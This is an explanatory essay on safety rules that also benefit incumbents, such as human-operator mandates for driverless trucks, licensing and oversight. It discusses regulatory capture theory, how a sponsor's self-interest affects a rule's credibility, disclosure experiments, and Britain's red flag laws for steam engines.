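# Safety rules that also protect incumbents, and what that does to their credibility

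## Rules that serve two purposes: the basic ideas

Some safety rules protect the public and also protect the jobs, fees or market position of the people who ask for them. In August 2026 the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the state over new rules that let companies apply for permits to run heavy trucks without a driver, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). A law requiring a human operator in the cab would keep someone there to take over when the software failed, and it would also preserve drivers' jobs. The union openly raises the threat to jobs, saying the new rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work, according to Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026).

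A *dual-purpose rule* is a law that its supporters justify by public safety and that also materially benefits an identifiable group. Often the group consists of *incumbents*, meaning workers, professions or companies already established in a market, whom a rule can shield from newcomers. The two purposes are logically independent. An operator in the cab prevents the same number of crashes, possibly none, whether or not a union lobbied for the requirement. The lobbying affects the rule's *credibility*, which is how far people believe that the rule exists to improve safety and does improve it. Researchers have run experiments on how a known motive shifts that belief.

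### Three common forms

A *human-presence mandate* is a law requiring a person to be physically on hand while a machine does the work, such as an operator in a truck cab. Its benefit to workers is easy to count, since every machine in service needs at least one paid person. *Licensing* forbids an activity to anyone without official permission. It benefits those who already have permission, and the benefit grows as permission gets harder to obtain. An *oversight mandate* requires a qualified person or outside body to review or approve what a worker or system does, and the reviewer gains a fee, a job or some control over a competitor.

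Medicine combines licensing with oversight. A health profession's *scope of practice* defines which tasks the law lets its members perform and under whose supervision. If nurses may prescribe drugs only under a physician, the patient may get a useful second check, and the physician gets a say over people who could compete for the same patients. People have also proposed oversight mandates for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The reviewer there might be an *independent evaluator*, an outside body that tests an AI company's models or safety practices.

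### Why lawmakers adopt them

The standard explanation starts with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. His reasoning depends on who has a motive to pay attention.

A hypothetical rule costs each of 10 million households $3 a year and raises the income of each of 10,000 protected workers by $2,000 a year. The households lose $30 million, the workers gain $20 million, and the country as a whole is $10 million worse off. A household has little reason to study a rule that costs it $3, but the workers have every reason to pay dues, hire a lobbyist and vote on this issue alone. Elections don't correct the imbalance, because a voter chooses one representative for hundreds of issues at once. Stigler pointed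 out that a legislator who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, while the people spared ten small costs barely notice.

This explains why small groups with large stakes win, but not why they ask for rules when they could ask for money. Stigler argued that a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps them out. His example was the American quotas on imported oil, which supporters justified by national defence. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refinery.

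Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, saw this mechanism at work. In Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection of essays on Stigler's article, he recalled serving in 1970 and 1971 on a federal committee that wanted more competition in trucking and rail freight. The truckers and the Teamsters lobbied hard against the change, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain from it, hardly lobbied. Then Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the committee and explained that most of the 435 members had a few truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts, and the reform failed. The rules governed prices and entry more than safety, but legislators face the same electoral pressures over safety rules.

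Stigler did not think that an industry gets everything it asks for. He noted that official procedures take up its time and money, and that politics gives powerful outsiders a say in its affairs. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) went further and centred the theory on how the regulator balances rival interests. In its simplest version, a regulator sets a price p to maximise political support M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and rises with profit, because the industry rewards regulators who help it. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a slightly lower price reduces profit very little, while consumers notice the saving. A regulator who wants support therefore always sets the price below the monopoly price. Applied to safety, the model suggests that rules will give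 incumbents part of what they wanted and the public part of the protection it was promised.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Neither economist said much about the moral arguments that accompany such rules, but Bruce Yandle did. He joined a White House economic council in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found that many of them already knew it. He was more puzzled that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing one. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of some American states that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the bans closed every legal competitor for a day. The title has since become the usual name for a coalition in which one group makes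 the moral case for a rule and another profits from it.

According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), the Baptists supply a public justification that a politician can repeat with pride, and the bootleggers supply money and political effort out of their expected profits. He thought neither group could succeed alone. After the law passes, the Baptists also watch for violations and complain about them, which benefits the bootleggers without their having to do it themselves.

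Bootleggers and Baptists can support the same law without conspiring or even meeting, and the Baptists need not know that the bootleggers exist. Each group has its own reasons for wanting the law, and a legislator can satisfy both with one vote. But the groups want different results, and this leaves traces in the law's details. Bootleggers will support a ban on Sunday sales but would oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, which would reduce their own sales.

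Yandle included labor in the theory from the start. He listed protection from technological change among the things that industry and labor both want from regulators, which fits the case of driverless trucks rather well. He later applied the theory to the licensing of AI developers in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. The metaphor can mislead, though, because it assigns the two motives to separate groups, and a truck driver may hold both.

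### Four situations that look alike

Opponents of a dual-purpose rule often call its safety case a *pretext*, a stated reason that is not the real one, and sometimes they are right. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railroad stations to a payload of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Weight limits normally protect roads and bridges, but the number of stations a truck serves does not change the load it puts on the road. Trucks running between two stations did, however, compete with the railroad. Stigler, who reported the limits, did not report the legislators' arguments for them, so the pretext is an inference, though an easy one to draw. When he compared the states, however, he found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the railroads specialised in long hauls that trucks could not yet threaten,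 and where more of the highways had a good surface. Ordinary concern for the roads would explain the last of these. In most states, then, the limits probably reflected both the railroads' interest and the condition of the roads.

People can demand a human operator out of sincere concern for both safety and their jobs. A truck driver who spends the working week among other heavy trucks has good reason to worry about the software that steers them, and also has a wage to lose. The open talk of 400,000 jobs in California fits this explanation better than it fits a pretext, since people seldom announce a motive they are trying to hide.

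A rule can also be adopted for good reasons and kept for worse ones. The federal workplace safety agency limited cotton dust, which damages the lungs of textile workers. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Kip Viscusi's observation that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had paid to comply with it, presumably because the same expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss don't accept this as proven. Inertia, public support or the many veto points in American lawmaking would also keep a rule in place. Fire departments may be a clearer case of an interest group preserving a policy after the need for it has declined, though the policy concerns staffing and not any one safety rule. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires in the United States fell by 43 percent and the number of firefighters rose by 54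 percent. Andrei Shleifer, in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, blamed ignorance for the original policy and firefighters' unions for the difficulty of ending it.

Finally, a rule can have a real purpose and still be stricter or weaker than that purpose requires. Yandle's favourite case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that strip sulfur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulfur western coal. Producers of dirty eastern coal were delighted, since the cleaner coal had lost much of its advantage, and most environmental groups celebrated too. Sulfur pollution was a real problem, but the rule was stricter than necessary because it required one device, when a limit on emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to comply.

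### Capture by strict rules and by lax ones

*Regulatory capture* is the process by which a regulated group bends rules or regulators toward its own interest. Stigler usually gets the credit for the idea, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in his article. He was thinking mostly of strict regulation. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, had let no new major carrier start up between its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote.

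Companies can also capture a regulator to get fewer rules, weaker rules or gentle enforcement. The usual example is the Minerals Management Service, the agency that oversaw American offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven workers. Its staff had taken meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies they regulated, according to the blog post *Regulatory Capture*. But Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite research by Christopher Carrigan showing that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency toward the industry and given it conflicting aims. Moss and Carpenter also judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than industry pressure to expand it.

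The same company can support some regulation and oppose other regulation. Susan Dudley, another contributor to the Stigler collection, observed that large internet companies supported utility-style regulation of the firms that sell internet connections, but not of themselves. She also suspected that carmakers endorsed tougher national fuel standards in 2009 partly to avoid a patchwork of state ones. National rules can prevent such a patchwork through *preemption*, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower government's, as when US federal law displaces state law. A company that asks for regulation can therefore end up with less of it if the national rule is milder than the state rules it displaces.

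### The trouble with looking for winners

Yandle remarked that, once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to turn up everywhere. This should worry people who use the theory because, as the economist Roger Noll objected, every regulation affects the distribution of income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. In a later note, Stigler had invited the mistake of assuming that such gains were intended, by advising readers to infer what a law's makers wanted from what the law actually did.

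Stigler's method can go badly wrong, as drug approval shows. The established companies that stood to gain most from the 1938 and 1962 drug laws fought both as hard as they could, as Carpenter wrote in the same collection as Dudley. Stigler's method would imply that large firms wanted the rules, because they can more easily afford the high cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective. Peltzman himself makes this point about cost in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Carpenter had also built a mathematical model in which a perfectly honest regulator still treats older firms better because it has more data on them. Cass Sunstein, who reviewed federal regulations for the Obama administration, gave another example, the 2014 rule requiring rearview cameras in new cars. Carmakers strongly opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million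 a year.

The objection is right about benefits, but other kinds of evidence remain. Carpenter and Moss want three things before anyone alleges capture: a testable account of what the public interest requires, a shift in policy away from it, and proof that the group intended the shift and acted effectively to cause it. They admit that this demanding standard will miss some real cases. When it isn't met, the most telling sign is a rule whose details depend on who competes with the incumbent rather than on the hazard, as with the Texas truck limits. Sunstein scorned Stigler's general claim but found it entirely plausible for occupational licensing, one of the three forms described above.

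Even proven capture doesn't settle whether to keep a rule. Moss and Carpenter weigh a rule's benefits to the public against its costs and whatever the public loses through capture. If a rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million, a $15 million loss from capture makes it worse than it should be, but it is still worth $25 million. If the loss is $50 million, the public would be better off replacing or repealing the rule.

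### What to ask of a particular rule

Telling the four situations apart takes facts about each case, and five questions bring out most of them:

- What was the safety evidence when lawmakers adopted the rule, and what has come to light since?
- Who gained, and roughly how much?
- Did the people who gained admit it?
- What did opponents do with the second motive?
- What became of the rule?

The evidence comes first because strong evidence can make the other questions nearly irrelevant. If crash data showed that human operators prevented many deaths, the union's interest in the jobs would matter little. When a group admits that a rule also serves its own interests, the admission helps to show whether it sincerely cares about both safety and those interests or is using safety as a pretext. It helps only partly, since the group may be admitting an interest that everybody has already noticed.

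Opponents of a safety rule can have interests of their own. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the California union's course obstructionist. That may be right, but the companies that want to run trucks without drivers expect to save the drivers' wages, so their assurances about safety deserve as much skepticism as the union's warnings.

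Some laws include a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Most laws don't have one, so the rule lasts until someone with enough power wants it gone. By 1975 Ford, who had blocked the trucking reform in 1971, was president, inflation was rising, and Congress was covering the losses of a bankrupt railroad. He told his economic advisers that he wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months. Within five years every item on Peltzman's old list had become law.

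## How a second motive changes what people believe

A reader who knows nothing about a proposed safety rule might give it a 50 percent chance of reducing harm. An endorsement should raise that figure only if the endorser is more likely to support a rule that works than one that doesn't.

Suppose that half of 1,000 proposed safety rules work. An engineering society with no stake endorses a rule with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't. It therefore endorses 400 working rules and 100 others, so its endorsement should raise a reader's belief that a rule works from 50 to 80 percent. A union or company that profits from the rule endorses it with probability 0.95 if it works and 0.85 if it doesn't. It endorses 475 working rules and 425 others, so its endorsement should raise belief only to about 53 percent. A company that loses money from the rule endorses it with probability 0.4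 if it works and 0.02 if it doesn't. It endorses 200 working rules and 10 others, so its endorsement should raise belief to about 95 percent.

The same figures show how far a refusal to endorse should lower belief:

| Party | Endorses a rule that works | Endorses a rule that doesn't | Belief after it endorses | Belief after it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |
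| Profits from the rule | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Loses by the rule | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief, the odds after an endorsement equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio is 4 for the engineering society, about 1.1 for the party that profits and 20 for the party that loses. The last column applies to critics. A trucking company that would have to pay for human operators has an obvious reason to oppose them, so its refusal should lower belief only to 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for a refusal from the engineering society.

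Suppose a reader mistakes an endorser for a neutral expert and becomes 80 percent confident that the rule works. If the reader then learns that the endorser profits from the rule, that confidence should fall to 53 percent, roughly where it began. It should fall below 50 percent only if the endorser prefers rules that fail. A bootlegger does, because he wants a sales ban that leaves people drinking, but a union that wants an operator in every cab keeps the jobs whether or not the operators prevent crashes.

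Readers can reasonably lower their belief further when the interested party also chose which evidence they would see. Suppose a union would withhold unhelpful crash figures, so that the probability of it publishing any is 0.7 if the rule works and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the union endorses the rule but publishes no figures, belief should drop from 53 percent to about 27. A reader who based the original 50 percent on studies the union picked should lower that figure too.

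These probabilities are invented, and people on opposite sides of a real dispute would choose different ones. Someone who thinks that a union would back any job-saving rule would set both of the union's probabilities at 0.95, so its endorsement would not be evidence for or against the rule. An interested ally also does not weaken a neutral endorsement. If the engineering society and the union both support the rule, and neither influenced the other, belief should be about 82 percent. Similarly, the bootleggers' support in Yandle's example does not make the Baptists' endorsement less credible unless the bootleggers paid for it.

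### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Psychologists have been testing how people respond to a speaker's motives since at least the 1960s. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. He had nothing to gain from the policy, so his audience had little reason to suspect him of bending the truth to support it.

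Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later examined why this happens, in an experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The researchers wrote the description so that readers would start neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then argued for the overhaul. Some readers learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

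The lawyer persuaded readers less when his position was the one his background or audience would have led them to expect. If he had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but knew only one side of the issue. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they thought he was telling his listeners what they wanted to hear.

A truck driver's view of automated trucks can likewise be both sincere and one-sided. Defending the driver's honesty would answer the charge of pretext, but these results suggest it would not fully restore the weight of the driver's opinion.

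However, Wood noted that some earlier experiments had failed to produce this effect. In one, by Koeske and Crano in 1968, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. This may be because the speakers in these experiments gave arguments, which people can judge on their merits, whereas the parties in the worked example only say yes or no. Wood also assumed that people rely on clues about the speaker mainly when the subject matters little to them. People whose jobs or commutes depend on a rule might pay more attention to the arguments than students reading about an invented town.

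### Admitting the second motive

An endorser with an interest might do better to disclose it. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this in 2003 with companies that support good causes. Coppock (2003) reports in *Coming Clean* that 160 students read about unnamed firms selling baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. The software firm, for example, paid its employees to tutor people who could not use computers. In one version the firm said only that it hoped to relieve a major social problem. In the other it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software. The students rated each firm on a seven-point scale for qualities such as sincerity and trustworthiness.

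Firms whose interest was easy to see got lower ratings if they kept quiet about it, and admitting it did no apparent harm. Forehand and Grier concluded that people resent being deceived more than they resent the firm benefiting. But among students who had not noticed the interest on their own, firms that admitted it did worse than firms that stayed silent. Admitting an interest can therefore create suspicion in an audience that had none.

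On this evidence, the Teamsters lose little by talking openly about 400,000 jobs, because a drivers' union has an obvious interest in keeping drivers employed. A company whose gain from a safety rule is harder to spot has to choose between disclosing the gain, which loses some trust now, and saying nothing, which risks a larger loss when an opponent finds it.

Combining moral and selfish reasons can also backfire when the selfish reason concerns the listener. Feiler, Tost and Grant (2012) found that undergraduates reported weaker intentions to donate after reading appeals that gave both an altruistic and a self-interested reason than after reading appeals that gave either reason alone. In another of their experiments, on the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a charity for seriously ill children, students who read the combined appeal were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, and they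 resisted. A campaign that promises voters both safer roads and protection for their own jobs might meet the same resistance, though these experiments concerned donations, not support for a law.

People who disclose a conflict of interest are sometimes penalised more than they should be. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments on whether people wanted to keep an adviser who had given them good advice. Participants penalised advisers for disclosing a possible conflict of interest, even though the advice had been in the participants' best interest. In terms of the worked example, they were marking down the adviser's character as well as the evidence. Opponents who call a rule a union racket invite the same reaction, and if voters agree with them, a useful rule could end up with less support than if the union had never spoken.

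### When disclosure changes the advice

All these experiments hold the endorser's message fixed. In practice, an adviser who has to reveal a stake can respond by changing the advice, as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators and used six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. An adviser examined a jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds, and guessed its value. All estimators were paid for accuracy. Some advisers were paid for their estimator's accuracy, and others for how far the guess exceeded the true value. In one group with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

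| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the suggestions $4.00 higher on average. Estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, a change that was not statistically significant. Estimators who had received the warning therefore made errors about 0.8 of a standard deviation larger, and they earned less. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt free to push harder once they had warned the estimator.

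Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. People generally underestimate the value of a jar of coins, so inflated advice often happened to be closer to the truth, and a sensible estimator who discounted it could end up further away. He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants judged more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose a conflict about $255,000. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time estimators discounted the conflicted advice significantly, and doing so tended to make their guesses more accurate.

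Later work gives decent evidence that advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, but weaker evidence about how listeners respond. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published a fuller set of experiments, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and Sunita Sah repeated its main study in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. But Sah, like Cain and colleagues, found little or no sign that disclosure changed how estimators used the advice. When she pooled her results with the original ones, estimators still lost money under disclosure.

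Cain's dissertation also describes a small test of why a warning might not be enough. He and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, others that it came from someone trying to push it down, and others that it was random. Their answers shifted toward the figure by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. An interested party's number, such as a forecast of crashes or lost jobs, may keep influencing people's estimates even after they learn who produced it.

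Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made lying too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, so an adviser who went outside it was plainly lying, and feedback often exposed the lie. Church and Kuang let estimators punish bad advice, and the punishment worked every time. In real life, Cain and Banker say, most biased advisers believe what they are saying, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier results, which is a reason to discount his argument somewhat. But Church and Kuang had already conceded the point about punishment against their own interest, which makes that point more convincing.

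Debates over safety rules look more like Cain's coin-jar experiment than like the experiments in which lies could be detected. A union that says human operators prevent crashes, or a company that says they don't, can usually point to uncertain data and sincerely believe its own reading. If the laboratory results carry over, a group that has openly declared its interest might feel freer to overstate its case. This effect could be limited because opponents can challenge the claims and voters can reject advice without having to face the person who gave it. Competition between opposing sides seems to matter. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with reputations and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

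In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest lowered people's trust in advice but could increase the pressure they felt to follow it, because they did not want to deny the adviser a benefit. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, which covers three medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money, the same researchers found that people also fear that refusing advice after such a disclosure will look like an accusation. Both pressures should be weaker in a secret ballot, but a legislator who meets the same union officials every year may feel them strongly.

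### Traffic cameras and other near tests

None of these experiments concerned a safety rule. A direct test would be to describe the same rule to two groups, tell only one that its sponsor stood to gain, and ask both whether the rule would prevent harm. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published on a transport law or an AI company's call for regulation. The closest evidence is about traffic cameras, which many drivers suspect are there to raise money.

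*The End of Speed Traps and Ticket Quotas* (2024) describes a survey of Americans in which people who worried about revenue were more opposed to cameras and more distrustful of government. To try to remove the suspicion, the researchers had some respondents read a message explaining that the cameras were there for safety and that politicians could not use them to increase revenue, which falls over time because few drivers offend twice. Those who read it were two and a half times more likely to support automated enforcement, according to Streetsblog California's *Four Ways to Build a Better Automated Enforcement Program* (2022).

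That is a large effect, but the figure may describe odds. If more than 40 percent of the other respondents already supported cameras, support could not have risen two and a half times without passing 100 percent. If the figure does describe odds, support of 50 percent would rise to about 71 percent. The message denied the suspect motive, but it also stated the safety purpose and gave a fact about revenue, and any of these could have raised support. It also removed a suspicion that people already had, and creating a new one may not have an equal and opposite effect.

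Polls on speed cameras suggest that people can suspect a measure is meant to raise money and still support it. In a British survey of more than 1,000 people, IAM's *Public opinion of speed cameras*, 50 percent said that raising money was the cameras' primary aim, yet 79 percent supported them, so at least 29 percent held both views. In a NZ Herald poll of 1,000 New Zealanders, 72.7 percent said it was fair to use cameras against speeding and 50.3 percent believed that the cameras' main purpose was revenue, so at least 23 percent held both views. These people separated the government's motive from the value of the cameras. That might encourage a drivers' union that argues for human operators on safety grounds, although drivers can see cars slow down near a camera and can't easily see a crash that a human operator prevented.

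Experiments on AI have varied the respondent's stake, not the sponsor's. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology would affect work and then measured their support for regulation. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the information raised support among people who knew more about technology. So a threat to jobs can make people want a rule, but the result doesn't show how they judge a rule when someone else's job or profit is at stake.

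Bullock and colleagues used a nationally representative American survey from 2023, in which people with more trust in government tended to favour AI regulation and people with more trust in AI companies tended to favour it less. When a company proposes the rule, distrust of AI companies could therefore give people a reason both to want regulation and to suspect that version of it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent said that AI companies design their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves, and 9 percent said they do so mainly to protect the public. Both surveys measured opinions at one moment, so neither can separate the effect of a perceived motive from other reasons people distrust companies.

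### Trust in a law over years

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who read a short text or played a game and answered within the hour. A law may last for decades, and there is some reason to expect suspicion to fade over that time. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people discounted material from untrustworthy sources when they first read it, but came to accept it later as they stopped connecting it with the source. Readers might similarly remember that driverless trucks are dangerous and forget that a drivers' union told them so. But suspicion is less likely to fade in politics, because a rule's opponents have good reason to repeat who benefits each time the rule comes up for debate.

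Experience with the rule could matter more than memory. In the coin-jar experiment, estimators learned the true values after each of the last three rounds and still did no better, though Cain warns that three rounds is very little practice. The public gets worse feedback on a safety rule, because nobody reports how many accidents would have happened without it.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, used game theory to work out when trust in regulators could last. Their model has users, AI developers and regulators, and each group copies whichever behaviour earns the most. In the simplest version, a regulator who does the job properly bears a cost c for monitoring and a further cost for punishing developers who cheat, but gains nothing extra. Cutting corners always earns more, so trust collapses. The result changes if users can see each regulator's record and refuse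 to use AI systems overseen by a bad one. When all developers comply, the regulator's net gain from doing the job properly becomes bx − c, where b is the funding that depends on people using the systems and x is the share of users willing to trust a regulator with a good record. If b is 4 and c is 1, the net gain is positive once x exceeds one quarter.

The model assumes that people can observe how well a regulator performs, but it does not address whether they would look. It suggests that lasting trust depends less on the purity of the sponsors' motives than on a record that outsiders can check. The worked example supports this. Suppose the engineering society endorses one rule and a self-interested union endorses another, and people put the chance that each rule works at 80 percent and 53 percent. If several years of crash data for each rule are then ten times more likely if the rule works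 than if it doesn't, those figures rise to about 98 percent and 92 percent, and the gap shrinks from 27 points to 6. But if the union keeps the crash records, readers again have to ask which ones it left out.

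## Red flags, train crews and petrol attendants

Some laws that require a person to attend a machine are old enough to be judged by what happened later. Britain once required someone to walk ahead of steam engines on the road with a red flag, a rule Parliament dropped after 13 years. American states, and now the federal government, have set minimum crews for trains. In 1968 nearly half of the American states had laws against drivers filling their own tanks, and New Jersey has kept its ban for 77 years.

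### Steam engines on British roads

By the 1860s British farmers and contractors were using heavy steam engines to plough fields, thresh corn and haul waggons. The engines travelled between farms on public roads, where they frightened horses and filled narrow lanes. A law of 1861 limited them to ten miles an hour in the country and five in towns, and required at least two people to be in charge of each. It also allowed the Home Secretary to restrict them in any district where local people reported danger or inconvenience.

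These local restrictions hurt owners far more than the speed limit did. Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons in 1865 that he acted only on reasonable complaints, which he sent to the chief constable to check. He had then restricted engines in several districts to night travel, usually from ten or eleven in the evening until six or seven in the morning, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record. A ploughing engine in such a district could not travel by road to the next field during the day. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the House of Lords that night-only travel would force him to give the engines up.

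Supporters of the Locomotives Act 1865 offered it as the remedy. Hansard records that the Earl of Hardwicke, who introduced it in the Lords, said the Home Secretary's powers had almost stopped a valuable way of moving goods. The Act removed those powers, though it let town authorities set their own restrictions. In exchange, it cut the speed limits to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and raised the crew to three. One of the three had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag, warn people with horses, help the horses past and signal the engine to stop if necessary.

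MPs argued over where the man on foot should walk. One wanted him 100 yards ahead of the engine, and another replied that he might as well be in the next parish. A third thought that a man who did not have to go in front would spend his time chatting with the man on the engine. The Commons voted by 90 to 32 for *not more* than 60 yards. Lord Carnarvon then pointed out that a man five yards ahead would obey this rule but be too close to warn anybody, and the final Act required *not less* than 60. This concern for whether the rule would work suggests that safety was not just a pretext.

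The safety evidence consisted of anecdotes. Grey said that engines had caused fatal accidents. The MP Wykeham Martin had a certificate from the local authorities that engines had run through the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without a fatal accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats and frightened many people but no horses. Caithness drove an engine himself and so had an interest in saying that engines were safe, which is why his approval of the walker deserves more weight than his story about the horses. That approval was lukewarm, because he thought a driver who shut off steam on seeing a horse had done all that was required.

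### Did the railways ask for the red flag?

Popular histories often describe the 1865 Act as a favour to older forms of transport. "The growth of motor traffic", in the 1963 British government report *Traffic in Towns*, describes the Locomotive Acts as laws passed to protect the railways from steam coaches. The Independent (2015) attributed the 1865 Act to intense lobbying by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages.

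Contemporary records suggest otherwise. In a 2020 article on the Act, based on parliamentary papers and newspapers, John Agnew found that daytime bans on farm engines provoked the campaign for a new law. A delegation opposed to the bans met Grey in February 1865. Thomas Aveling, an engine manufacturer, joined the campaign and later published a 32-page guide to the new rules for owners and drivers. People who disliked engines tried to stop the bill. According to Hansard, an MP called Greenwood moved to reject it at its last stage in the Commons because it would let locomotives onto every kind of road. Nobody in these debates argued on behalf of a railway or coach company.

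Silence in Parliament doesn't rule out private lobbying by railway directors. But the story also gets the vehicles wrong. Steam coaches had carried passengers in the 1830s but had largely disappeared by 1865, when most of the engines on the road belonged to farms and haulage contractors. The story may be a memory of the earlier period, when steam coaches did have commercial enemies. Agnew mentions an omnibus driver convicted in 1833 of deliberately damaging a steam carriage. An MP recalled in 1877 that the trustees of a road near Glasgow had raised the tolls on a steam coach in the 1830s and then covered the road with broken stone. According to his account in Hansard, the coach's wheels broke daily until the strain burst the boiler and killed the passengers.

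Railways and coach owners probably benefited from the Act, since no passenger service could compete at four miles an hour, but that does not show that they asked for it. The newcomers are the group known to have lobbied, and they accepted a human-presence mandate because otherwise they would have had to stay off the roads in daylight.

Within months, Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent had issued new local orders, most of which again confined engines to the night or early morning.

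### The flag goes in 1878 and the walker in 1896

Parliament passed the 1865 Act as a temporary measure and kept renewing it. In 1873 a Commons committee took evidence on how the rules were working. Colonel Chaplin, an MP who wanted to replace the rules, told the Commons in 1877 that the flag was useless and that, according to the committee's evidence, it frightened horses. Another MP replied that 12 of the 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting engines. He thought the House should bear that interest in mind, though he did not accuse the witnesses of bias.

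That was a fair way to treat interested witnesses, and it leaves Chaplin's case reasonably sound. Even people who wanted engines off the roads had admitted to the committee that horses soon got used to the sight and sound of them. Because this admission went against their own interest, it is better evidence than anything the manufacturers said.

By the 1877 debate, opponents complained less about horses than about the damage that engines did to roads, which local ratepayers had to repair. One MP said that the upkeep of a road he knew had risen from £23 to £119 a mile after an engine began to use it. Others still defended the flag, though one conceded that it had often become a coloured rag on a little stick. Chaplin's bill would have replaced the flag with a red hatband bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters, which the same MP called "mere playing". Chaplin withdrew the bill after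 the minister responsible for local government said that he had prepared one of his own, but that it would have to wait for a law creating a uniform road authority.

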